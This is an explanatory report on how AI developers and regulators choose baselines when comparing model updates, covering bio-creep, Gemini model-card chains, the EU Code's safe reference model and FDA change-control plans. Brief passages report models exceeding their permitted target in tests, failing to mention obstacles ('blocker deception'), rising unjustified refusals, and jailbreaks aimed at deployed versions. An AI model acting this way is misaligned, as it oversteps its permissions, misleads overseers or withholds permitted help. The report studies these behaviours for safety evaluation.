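The all-versions rule relies on a version that is better now staying better later. Feng and colleagues made the models' scores rise and fall in waves in their last simulation. The proposed model was worse than the approved one on average, but its good periods coincided with the approved model's bad periods. Tests use data from the recent past, so the proposed model could pass during a good period and then get worse once it was in use.

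Under the all-versions rule, sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating. The gap is this large partly because the runs ended when the original model was doing unusually well. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 0.687 under the rule and 0.712 without updates, so the most careful rule tested still did worse than never updating. The simulations did not allow a return to older versions, but an AI developer that keeps its old weights can go back to the original model.

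Jailbreaks could change how AI models rank, because attackers concentrate on the version people are using. A new candidate may look robust until its release makes it the target. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) simulated a similar problem, in which conditions turned against each new version once it passed. Repeated testing against a fixed standard did poorly there, although it did well when conditions were stable. No single fixed rule was best in every setting.

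A model that is never updated can still become less accurate as conditions change. Feng also trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of online reviews written in January 2008, then left it unchanged. Its average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over the following decade.

### Which version to compare with

The best argument for comparing a new version with the last one is that users are about to move from one to the other and want to know whether the move will make them worse off. The two versions usually have similar abilities, so most tests apply to both, and engineers can trace a sudden drop to a short list of changes. But even if a hundred successive versions pass this comparison, developers can infer almost nothing from those results about the total loss of safety.

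Comparing with a fixed version limits the total loss to one margin, however many updates follow, and the developer has to keep only one old model running. But it doesn't protect later progress. If the fixed version scores 0.70 on both measures and the current version scores 0.80, a replacement may fall to 0.65 on one measure as long as it stays above 0.70 on the other. The developer can move the reference forward from time to time, but each move allows a further loss, and moving it at every update is the same as using the last-version rule.

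Comparing a new version with every approved version also protects improvements. Apart from testing errors, its score on each measure can't fall more than one margin below the best that any approved version achieved. However, this rule slows approval and requires keeping every approved version available. The best scores may also come from different versions, so a new model might have to come close to a combination of scores that no earlier version achieved.

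Zhang and colleagues mention another way to stop losses from accumulating, which is to set a budget for the total loss across all updates. If the budget is 0.05 and two updates lose 0.02 each, the next may lose at most 0.01. The developer doesn't have to compare each new version with every old one, but does have to measure each small loss accurately, since the measurement errors add up too.

### From two measures to hundreds

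Part of the evidence from Feng and colleagues applies directly to general-purpose AI models. If a developer allows a margin of loss and compares each new version only with the last, small losses can add up to more than the margin. The simulations show that such decline can happen, but not that it is common, because the steady-decline proposals were designed to pass the last-version rule. The simulations also supplied new patient data in every round, with the correct diagnosis for each patient, whereas chatbot developers rarely have an equally clear record of which answers did harm.

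The number of measures matters more. Feng and colleagues used two, while a general-purpose model may have hundreds, covering everything from medical advice to cyberattacks. With that many, at least one will almost always rise by luck, so requiring a rise rules out almost nothing. A new version could pass because its tone is slightly friendlier, even if it has become worse at refusing requests about weapons. However, the definition permits a different margin for each measure, so a developer could set the margin close to zero for the most serious harms.

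Meanwhile, proving that no measure has fallen too far becomes much harder as measures are added. Suppose an update is harmless and has a 95% chance of passing on each of 100 independent measures. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. A developer might respond by blocking updates only when a test clearly shows harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update whose performance had declined slightly too far on one of 32 groups of test cases. This policy let the update through 99.7% of the time, while a strict non-inferiority test on every group let it through 2.6% of the time.

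The strict test can be impossible to pass. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small models that recognise handwritten digits, allowing a drop of up to 3 percentage points on each digit and using about 36 test images per digit. Further training had raised average accuracy, but no proposed update passed. Their formula makes few assumptions about the data, and at a 5% error rate it gives a margin of error of about 41 points for 36 images. A new version would therefore have had to beat the old one by 38 points on each digit to show that it was no more than 3 points worse. Even if the two versions had equal scores, the test would have required about 6,700 images per digit. Methods suited to the data would need fewer images, but a developer with hundreds of safety metrics will probably have to reserve the strict test for the most serious ones.

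### A limit that no version may cross

All the comparisons so far are relative, so they can miss a decline that affects every version equally. If criminals find a trick that doubles the violation rates of both the old and new models, the new one still passes as no worse. Feng notes that existing methods for updating models automatically had the same weakness, because they were guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best available series of versions, which could itself be very poor.

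The remedy in Feng's 2020 study is to let the software decline to make a prediction, for example by referring the patient to a doctor. Each referral counts as a fixed penalty. If the available models start to do worse than that penalty, the system refers more patients, so its average penalty can't exceed the referral penalty by more than a chosen margin. This guarantee holds only if conditions change gradually. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be to pass a request to a person or switch off a feature when no version is safe enough.

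Abbas and colleagues propose an absolute limit on the probability of each type of severe failure. A system must meet all the limits before anyone weighs its benefits against its drawbacks, so greater usefulness can't make up for exceeding one. They want the limits to hold for each affected group and not just on average. They also argue that the operator should not set the limits alone, because looser limits make more of its products look acceptable.

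An absolute limit is the only one of these standards that directly sets how much harm is tolerable, and it doesn't require an old version for comparison. But somebody has to justify the number, and severe failures are so rare that they are hard to measure. If a model completes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 requests would therefore take about 300,000 tests with no failures.

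A limit on its own also allows a large decline. Suppose the limit is a 2% violation rate, the current version is at 0.5%, and each update adds 0.3 percentage points. Five updates would quadruple the rate to 2%, and the limit would block only the sixth. A developer needs both a limit, to rule out unacceptable versions, and a comparison with a fixed or best earlier version, to prevent a slow drift towards the limit.

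### Keeping an old test set beside a fresh one

Long-term comparison works best with a test that stays the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of test cases that covers a product's main uses and known failures. The developer runs it whenever the model, the prompts, the document retrieval method or a large part of the document collection changes. The wording of the answers may differ, but a weaker refusal or a new factual error counts as a regression.

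*Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, ran one fixed test set on four successive versions of a classifier and compared each version with its predecessor. The 81 comparisons across three updates found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Its developers could also use the stored results to compare the fourth version directly with the first.

A frozen test set loses its value if developers learn to pass it. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, using each result to choose the next change. The original model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. With an ordinary test at each step, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the test showed an improvement of at least 0.02 in the model's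 ability to rank patients by risk, but that ability had fallen by 0.025 on average. They propose telling the developer only whether each change passed, and spreading one error allowance over all the tests.

This developer was trying to exploit the test, but engineers who study failed prompts and train the next model to handle them could produce the same effect without intending to. New test cases reduce this risk. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a persistent regression set and a fresh set that reflects changes in use, because a fixed test is not enough when models, tools and policies keep changing. Running the old version on the fresh set too makes the results easier to interpret. If both versions do badly on it, conditions have probably become harder, but if only the new version does, there is a regression that the persistent set missed.

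The grader has to stay the same too. Many developers use a language model to mark answers, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that score essays. All five changed how strictly the models marked, and none passed a test of whether the scores agreed with the reference scores as well as they had before the update.

### Counting the outcomes that changed

Abbas and colleagues also suggest counting how often an update changes the type of outcome. For each request, the tester records whether the system answered, declined, passed the case to a person or authorised an action. The statistic is the share of requests for which the new version's outcome differs from the old one's:

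D = Pr[outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version].

Suppose two versions each refuse 100 of 1,000 requests, but the new version answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is 10% both times, while D is 6%, and the tester has 60 changed requests to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. D misses a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same, such as a correct dose of medicine that becomes a wrong one, so Abbas and colleagues say testers should score correctness separately.

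Testers who care mainly about losses can count only the items that got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* uses the negative flip rate, the share of items the old version got right that the new one gets wrong. All five main updates in the paper raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old versions had solved, and every update lost at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved. These are small samples of programming tasks, but a safety test could likewise count the harmful requests that the old version handled safely and the new one does not.

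Small changes in outcomes can accumulate just as small losses do. If each of ten updates changes 2% of outcomes, the tenth version may differ from the original on up to 20% of requests, or on none if later updates reversed the earlier changes. The tester can't work out the total difference from the ten separate figures, so they also have to calculate D directly between the original and the current version.

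## What developers and regulators compare new models with

Google has mostly compared the safety of its new models with that of the previous version. For each new Gemini model, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, publishes a model card, a short document that describes the model and summarises its test results. Most of the safety results are differences from one earlier model, so readers who want to compare models further apart have to add up the differences between successive versions.

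### Seven Gemini models in a row

Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model broke safety policies on an automated text test 1.17 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports a fall of 0.4 points from 3.7 to 3.8. If the test stayed the same, 3.8 broke the policies less often than 3.7 but still 0.77 points more often than 3.6.

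On a similar test in several languages, where positive changes are worse, the two steps from 3.6 to 3.8 were −0.48 and +5.4 points, a net decline of 4.92 points. Comparing 3.8 with its predecessor shows the decline. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that 3.6 had itself improved on 3.5 by 5.45 points. The September update undid most of the earlier gains, so 3.8 is only 0.53 points better than 3.5.

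Google DeepMind also compared earlier Flash models with older versions. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares that model with Gemini 3 Flash, its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares 3 with 2.5, and its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares 2.5 with 2.0. The series of comparisons ends with 3.8, the latest model in the main Flash line listed in Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, in late November 2026.

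The table gives each step in percentage points, followed by the running total since Gemini 2.0 Flash. A positive number means more violations.

| Model | Text: step | Text: total | Multilingual: step | Multilingual: total | Images: step | Images: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | +8.7 | +8.7 | +1.55 | +1.55 | +12.9 | +12.9 |
| 3 Flash | −3.1 | +5.6 | +0.1 | +1.65 | −2.3 | +10.6 |
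| 3.5 Flash | −3.9 | +1.7 | −2.6 | −0.95 | 0 | +10.6 |
| 3.6 Flash | −1.35 | +0.35 | −5.45 | −6.40 | 0 | +10.6 |
| 3.7 Flash | +1.17 | +1.52 | −0.48 | −6.88 | 0 | +10.6 |
| 3.8 Flash | −0.4 | +1.12 | +5.4 | −1.48 | 0 | +10.6 |

Four of the five updates after 2.5 Flash lowered the rate of text violations, but together the updates did not quite reverse the rise that came with 2.5. Adding up the changes puts the rate for 3.8 at 7.58 points below that of 2.5 and 1.12 points above that of 2.0.

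The image results are the clearest case of a baseline that hides an earlier change. The total has stood at 10.6 points above 2.0 Flash since December 2025, but the last four cards all list no change in image safety, which would reassure anyone who compares each model with the one before. Like the young fishers who thought sharks were naturally rare, someone who started reading the cards with 3.5 Flash would have no reason to suspect the earlier increase.

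The cards also show a series of small increases in unjustified refusals, where the model turns down a borderline request that it could have answered safely. The rate fell by 10.4 points from 2.5 to 3, then rose with each of the next four models, by 0.8, 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1 points. Google DeepMind described refusals as low every time, although the rises total 2.99 points. This resembles bio-creep, but the loss is in usefulness rather than safety, and 3.8 still refuses such requests less often than 2.5 did.

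### Differences without rates

None of these cards gives the violation rate itself, so a customer can't tell whether a rise of 1.17 percentage points means the rate doubled from 1.17% or barely moved from 40%.

Readers can at least work out a minimum violation rate from a reported change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists a 10.4-point fall in text violations from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rate can't go below zero, so the automated grader must have found violations in at least 10.4% of the older model's answers. Similarly, a rise of 5.4 points means 3.8 Flash has a rate of at least 5.4% on the multilingual test.

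The cards also leave out the number of prompts, which readers need to judge whether a difference is due to chance. With rates near 5% and 1,000 independent prompts per model, the standard error of a difference is about one percentage point. Chance could then easily explain the 0.4-point improvement from 3.7 to 3.8, but almost certainly not the multilingual decline.

Google DeepMind's verbal summaries aren't a reliable guide to how much safety changed. The company wrote that a new model "outperforms" the old one when multilingual violations fell by 5.45 points, but that safety in other languages had "regressed slightly" when they rose by 5.4 points. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes 3.1 Pro as outperforming 3 Pro on safety, although text and multilingual violations both rose by about 0.1 points and only image violations fell, by 0.33. Changes that small probably mean nothing,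 so "about the same" would have been a better description.

Some footnotes leave it unclear which model is the baseline. Each card includes a score for the tone of the model's refusals, and most add a footnote on how to read it. For 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, the footnote names the same baseline as the table. For 3.7 and 3.8, the table names the direct predecessor but the footnote names Gemini 3 Flash. The card for 3.1 Pro has the same mismatch, with 3 Pro in the table and 2.5 Pro in the footnote.

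If the tables are right, the successive changes in tone were +8.9, −3.31, −0.47 and +0.2, and 3.8 Flash scores 5.32 points better than 3 Flash. If the footnotes are right, it scores only 0.2 points better. The tables are probably right, because the footnotes would imply that tone fell by about six points between 3.6 and 3.7, and Google DeepMind described those models as similar in tone. The footnotes look like text copied from earlier cards and not updated.

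### What a changing test does to the chain

The sums in the table depend on results being comparable across model cards. In every one of these cards, Google DeepMind warns that it has improved its evaluations and that the results are therefore not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The wording of this warning has hardly changed since June 2025, so readers can't tell whether the tests changed each time, including between the cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, which are dated only 20 days apart.

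The notice weakens totals added up across several versions, but not the change from one version to the next, provided that both models took the same test. Suppose that 3.6 violated the rules on 5% of prompts in August's test and 3.7 on 6.17%. Engineers then add new prompts, and on September's test the rates are 9% for 3.6, 8% for 3.7 and 7.6% for 3.8. These invented rates fit both published changes, +1.17 and −0.4 percentage points. Adding those changes makes 3.8 appear 0.77 points worse than 3.6, but on September's test it is 1.4 points better.

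Google could settle the question by running 3.6 on the September test and adding a column to the card. Google DeepMind did something similar in June 2025, when it compared both the April preview of 2.5 Flash and the finished version with 2.0 Flash. Text violations were 4.1 points above that baseline for the preview and 8.7 points above it for the finished version. With both comparisons, readers could see that text violations rose 4.6 points between the two versions, and that 9.6 points of the 12.9-point image decline were already present in the preview.

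The card for 3 Flash names the earlier model only as "Gemini 2.5 Flash", and at least two versions with different results had that name. If Google compared 3 Flash with a version other than the one released in June, every total from the second row of the table onwards is off by the difference between those two versions' results.

### False positives and manual review

Google DeepMind's fullest explanation for scores that get worse concerns 2.5 Flash. The company had trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to answer requests that earlier models had wrongly refused. The model's score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points, and violations increased along with it.

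The company expects its automated results to vary, so staff read the flagged answers to look for egregious or dangerous material. They found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives, meaning harmless answers the grader had marked as violations, or violations that staff did not consider egregious. These violations came mainly in response to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction. In separate tests, with prompts kept from the development team, 2.5 Flash was about as safe as 2.0 Flash.

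These separate tests are the best reason to doubt that 2.5 Flash was much less safe. They also make the 10.6-point image total look less alarming, since most of it dates from that release. The argument from false positives is weaker. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of both models' answers adds nothing to the difference between them. False positives can explain a rise only if the grader makes more of them on the new model's answers, and the cards don't give a false-positive rate for either model.

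The later cards repeat the conclusion of the manual review without the details. They describe a review of losses but no check of gains, although grader errors will also produce some false gains. The review also limits how severe a violation may be, but not how many mild violations are acceptable, so each new model can have a few more mild violations than its predecessor and still pass.

### Which models get a full assessment

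Google DeepMind uses absolute limits for the gravest risks. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. An alert threshold below each level serves as a warning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse and loss of control against such levels.

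Developers do not fully assess every model. Google DeepMind fully assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and inferred from the results that 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash were unlikely to reach any critical level. It then fully assessed 3.7 Flash and relied on that assessment for 3.8. In each case, it used a fully assessed model as the reference. It based its conclusion about 3.6 on 3.1 Pro rather than 3.5, so an error about 3.5 could not carry over to 3.6.

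The assessment of 3.7 Flash shows why developers need to repeat the full tests. In February, Google DeepMind found 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August, it found that 3.7 Flash had reached that threshold, because some expert testers got accurate, usable information about every stage of two harmful scenarios. The company still placed the model below the critical level, since average results were modest and experts had to steer it to some of the details. Google DeepMind had also revised its framework in April, so the different finding may partly reflect that revision.

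Google DeepMind calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. That reasoning doesn't cover 3.8 Flash on weapons or cyberattacks, because 3.7 had already passed the alert threshold for both. The argument for 3.8 therefore depends on Google DeepMind's finding that it has no meaningful new capabilities in these areas compared with 3.7. The company also ran extra cybersecurity tests on 3.5 and 3.6 because earlier models had reached the alert threshold, but the card for 3.8 does not describe any such tests.

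Google's human testers use two baselines for Flash models. They compare each model's compliance with content policies against its predecessor's. Since May 2026, they have also compared each model with Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems outside those policies. This second baseline has stayed the same across four models, but the only published result is that testers found no egregious concerns.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic report

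OpenAI and Anthropic publish actual rates for many of their safety tests, often for several models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. A card in Google's format would give only the difference, −48 points, which could equally describe a fall from 90% to 42%.

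For its November 2026 models, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra as the baseline. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds detail to the mixed results in the system card. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they were more likely to fail to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced this tendency in Codex by adding instructions. On this measure, the decline is therefore smaller in Codex than in the model itself, and a company that builds its own product on GPT-6.2 Astra may see the larger decline unless it writes similar instructions.

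The tests for such omissions show how a baseline can be missing from the published record. OpenAI's November report has a section on "blocker deception", as does its October report on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But its September report on GPT-6 Astra lists no test of that name, only tests for deception about coding and about a broken search tool. Unless OpenAI renamed a test, a reader with just the September and November reports can't check the comparison with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could still make that comparison because it could run GPT-6 Astra again.

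Anthropic often compares a new model with both its direct predecessor and models from other product lines. The comparison across product lines let readers see that Mythos 5.1 refused fewer harmful computer tasks than Opus 5.

Even so, these comparisons mostly include only the last few releases. The OpenAI models tested beside GPT-6 Astra were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, not the original GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Including older models would be hard for tests that require abilities they lack, but not for simple tests such as refusals in conversation.

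Readers can also miss a slow change. Mowshowitz wrote that he tried to skip results in the GPT-6.2 system card that looked the way one would expect. That is a sensible way to read a long document, but if readers base their expectations on the previous card, each small decline may look normal.

### The EU's safe reference model

In the European Union, a developer can qualify for lighter duties by showing that a new model is no riskier than an earlier one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical,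 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside testing for a particular risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Appendix 2 of the chapter defines both terms.

A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

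1. It went on the market before publication of the chapter, or it has completed the Code's full process of assessing and reducing systemic risk. In the second case, the developer must have judged the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the developer's report on the model.
2. The developer of the new model knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted with a developer's own models. Otherwise, the developer needs access to everything that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
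3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

A model is a safe reference only for particular risks. An old model might be a safe reference for manipulation but not for cyberattacks, if criminals have since found a way to use it to break into computers.

The new model must meet three further conditions to count as similarly safe or safer. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model's scores on suitable light-weight benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Finally, there must be no known difference in the models' design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that could foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

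The benchmark condition requires lower scores because the benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at finding security flaws. A new model that scores higher than the reference model on questions about viruses will fail the condition even if it refuses every request to make a virus. The rule therefore detects gains in capability that refusal rates don't measure, but a more capable model can't qualify for the exemption through better safeguards alone.

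The Code doesn't set a numerical threshold for "negligible". On a test with 200 questions where both models score about 60%, the standard error of the difference is nearly five points if the results are independent. A developer could then mistake a real gain of three points for noise, so a small test makes the condition easier to meet.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another safe reference model that its own model can match, or to carry out the duties it had skipped. Approval under this rule is therefore provisional, unlike in the Gemini comparisons, but a model can stay on the market for up to six months after its reference loses that status before anyone completes the missing tests.

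### Does the full assessment stop a chain?

Suppose model A has gone through the Code's full process. Model B scores slightly higher than A on a dangerous-capability benchmark, but within the margin, and skips the outside evaluation. Its developer then wants to compare model C with B, and later D with C. If the Code allowed this, ten steps of one point each could raise the benchmark score by ten points without any outside evaluation.

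The condition of a full assessment seems to rule out using B as the reference for C. B skipped part of the process, so it cannot be a safe reference model. C has to be compared with A, which limits the total increase to a single margin. A developer might object that B completed the process because the Code excused it from the outside tests, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the rule for lost references, which requires the developer to carry out the skipped duties. It would be better if the AI Office stated explicitly that a model approved by comparison cannot serve as a reference.

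Risk can still rise through a series of fully assessed models. If B goes through a full assessment and its developer judges the higher risk acceptable, B becomes a reference for C. Each such increase requires a full assessment, so it can't go unnoticed, and risk can't rise above the level the developer has defined as acceptable. Under the Code, however, developers write these acceptance criteria themselves. The comparison rule prevents drift only between full assessments, so if a developer loosens its criteria, risk can keep rising from one full assessment to the next.

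Google takes the same approach with its Flash models, since 3.6 and 3.8 each relied on a fully assessed model. That doesn't make either of them "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, which sets its own conditions for that status.

The exception for older models is harder to defend on safety grounds. It lets a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 serve as a safe reference without having gone through the Code's process. The Code was published on that date, but nobody knew then whether the models on sale were safe. North American ecologists who use the time just before European settlement as a baseline at least pick a date when human influence changed. The practical argument for the exception is that without it no developer would have had a reference model when the Code began.

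Two things limit the damage. First, older models still have to meet the other conditions, so a developer can't use one that it has good reason to think unsafe. Second, they are less capable than today's leading models. GPT-6 Astra could hardly score as low as GPT-4o on tests of dangerous capabilities, so the exception will mainly help developers of smaller models, and it will help them less every year. The developer still has to say exactly which version it means, because several versions of GPT-4o were on the market before July 2025, including the sycophantic April update.

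### Ten years of documents

Signatories to the Code must keep documentation on each model for at least ten years after it goes on the market. This includes a detailed description of its design, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards, all of which the AI Office can request.

Ten years is much longer than most models stay in use, and the records will help answer questions that published cards leave open, such as whether a test changed between two versions. A regulator in 2035 could find out what Google or OpenAI measured in 2026 and how. But the duty to keep documents does not extend to weights, so it would not let the regulator run a new test on an old model. Anthropic's promise to keep its weights goes further, but it is voluntary and gives regulators no right to use them.

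### The FDA's rule for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration has dealt with the same problem for medical software. In December 2022, Congress allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. Feng and colleagues had worried that this arrangement could lead to bio-creep.

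Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software, each change has to meet acceptance criteria that the manufacturer set before making it. Tests must show that the changed part of the device meets its specification and that the parts meant to stay the same still meet theirs. An update that fails can't go ahead under the plan, and a change outside the plan may need a new application. Because the FDA reviews the criteria along with the original device, small declines from one update to the next can't lower them.

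Many new medical devices reach the US market because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the law requires the new device to be compared with the version of the predicate that the FDA cleared or approved, without any changes made later under the plan.

For example, the FDA might clear software that detects 90% of tumours, with a plan that allows updates as long as detection stays at 87% or more. After three updates, the software detects 88%. A manufacturer that wants to show its new product is equivalent to this software has to compare it with the 90% version, so losses under the plan don't become the new standard. Improvements don't either, so the comparison would still be with the 90% version if the updates had raised detection to 95%.

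The FDA's rule and the EU's share the idea that a version which changed or passed under lighter scrutiny should not become the baseline for the next. They also share a gap. The FDA's rule keeps the baseline from shifting through updates within one clearance, but once the FDA clears a new product at, say, 89%, the next manufacturer can use that product as its predicate and compare its device with 89%.

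## Comparing with competitors' models and with the world before AI

A medical device maker can choose another company's product as its predicate. Some AI developers have similarly said they may relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. They justify this by citing marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Total risk, also called absolute risk, is the risk with no baseline subtracted.

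### Why a difference can be easier to measure than a total

No AI system has yet caused a pandemic, so nobody can calculate the yearly chance of an AI-caused pandemic by counting past cases. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that such events are too rare and too dependent on circumstances to estimate reliably, but that comparisons can still be meaningful. For example, a tester might not know whether the chance of an attack is one in a thousand or one in a million, but could still find that novices get further through a laboratory procedure with a new model than with an old one.

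*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes comparing systems without ground truth, meaning a record of the correct answers or actual outcomes. Such a record may be impossible to obtain, since a court cannot learn what a defendant it kept in jail would have done on bail. It may arrive years late, as when a supplier is eventually found to be a fraud, or cost too much to collect. Sometimes an organisation could easily collect it but prefers not to find out how accurate its staff are.

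In their example, two people at an organisation score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if the scores are too far apart. The organisation wants to replace one of the scorers with a language model but doesn't know which past scores were right. It can still give both systems the same applications and measure how much the scores change when someone repeats or rewords the input. In their scheme, one system beats another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither beats the other, the two are incomparable.

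The method is useful for finding where two systems disagree, but consistency is weak evidence of safety. A model that marked down every applicant from one region would be perfectly consistent. The method also assumes that the existing process carries an acceptable risk. Chen, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people usually accept such a process because it has not failed badly or because they have nothing better, which is how NASA came to accept damaged seals.

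The case for judging a new system by its marginal risk is strongest when it replaces the old one, because the difference in risk between them is then the change in total risk. But a new chatbot usually joins those already on the market. If it is as risky as a competitor's, the difference is zero, yet the public now faces two risky chatbots instead of one.

### Before AI or after it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

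Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous procedure with 2023 tools, a 10% chance with the best model now on sale and an 11% chance with a new model. The new model adds nine percentage points over the 2023 tools (the pre-AI baseline) but only one over the best model now on sale (the post-AI baseline). Both figures are correct, but if the developer reports only the second, the new model will seem almost harmless.

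The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a fixed historical standard is clear and consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A standard that moves with the market avoids that problem but may allow "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the same danger a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

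An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Four developers each release three models a year, and all follow the rule that a new model may raise the current total risk of a catastrophe by at most 10%. The risk starts at 1 in 1,000 a year, and every release raises it by the full 10%.

| Releases so far (invented) | Rise caused by the latest release | Total risk compared with the start |
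|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 times |
| 4 | 10% | 1.46 times |
| 5 | 10% | 1.61 times |
| 12 (one year) | 10% | 3.14 times |
| 24 (two years) | 10% | 9.85 times |

After two years the risk is almost 1 in 100, although every release satisfied the rule. A limit of 1.5 times the starting level would have blocked the fifth release.

This is bio-creep spread across several companies, which makes it harder to see. Each developer made only six of the 24 releases, so a company that checked its whole history would find six rises of 10%, which compound to 77%, while the public faced a nearly tenfold increase. The rule is also easy to get around. A developer whose next model would raise the risk by 21% could release an intermediate model first and take two permitted steps of 10%. The calculation leaves out better defences, which could lower the risk between releases.

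Marginal risk has another awkward property. Suppose existing models together have a probability T of causing a catastrophe, and a new model has an independent probability p of causing one. The total probability becomes T + p(1 − T), so the new model adds

marginal risk = p × (1 − T).

If p is 10%, the model adds 10 percentage points when nothing else is dangerous, 5 points when T is 50%, and 1 point when T is 90%. The same model therefore looks safer as other dangers grow, so a rule that limits only marginal risk is most permissive when total risk is highest. This applies to disasters so large that a second one would hardly matter, but not to smaller harms, such as bad medical advice, which add up.

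The choice of baseline matters particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing them with existing tools and with companies' closed models, and considers the added risk minimal if the same capabilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It finds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. Accessibility matters because a closed model may be able to plan a cyberattack while its filters stop almost everyone from using it that way. An open model with the same ability but no filters would then add a great deal of risk, so testers should compare what an attacker can get from each.

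### Competitors in company safety policies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing the most serious risks of their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | What its framework provided for in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
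| OpenAI | It might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels if similar public models had weaker security |
| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
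| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had an explicit clause about relaxing safeguards in response to a less careful developer and explained their reasoning. Microsoft and Amazon described how to measure danger. Amazon's "existing tools" may or may not include other AI models.

If read literally, Meta's definition has a strange consequence when two companies each have a model that could guide someone through the same attack. Neither model is critical, because the attack could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

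Anthropic later broadened its clause. Its 2023 policy mentioned loosening restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk for the world. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

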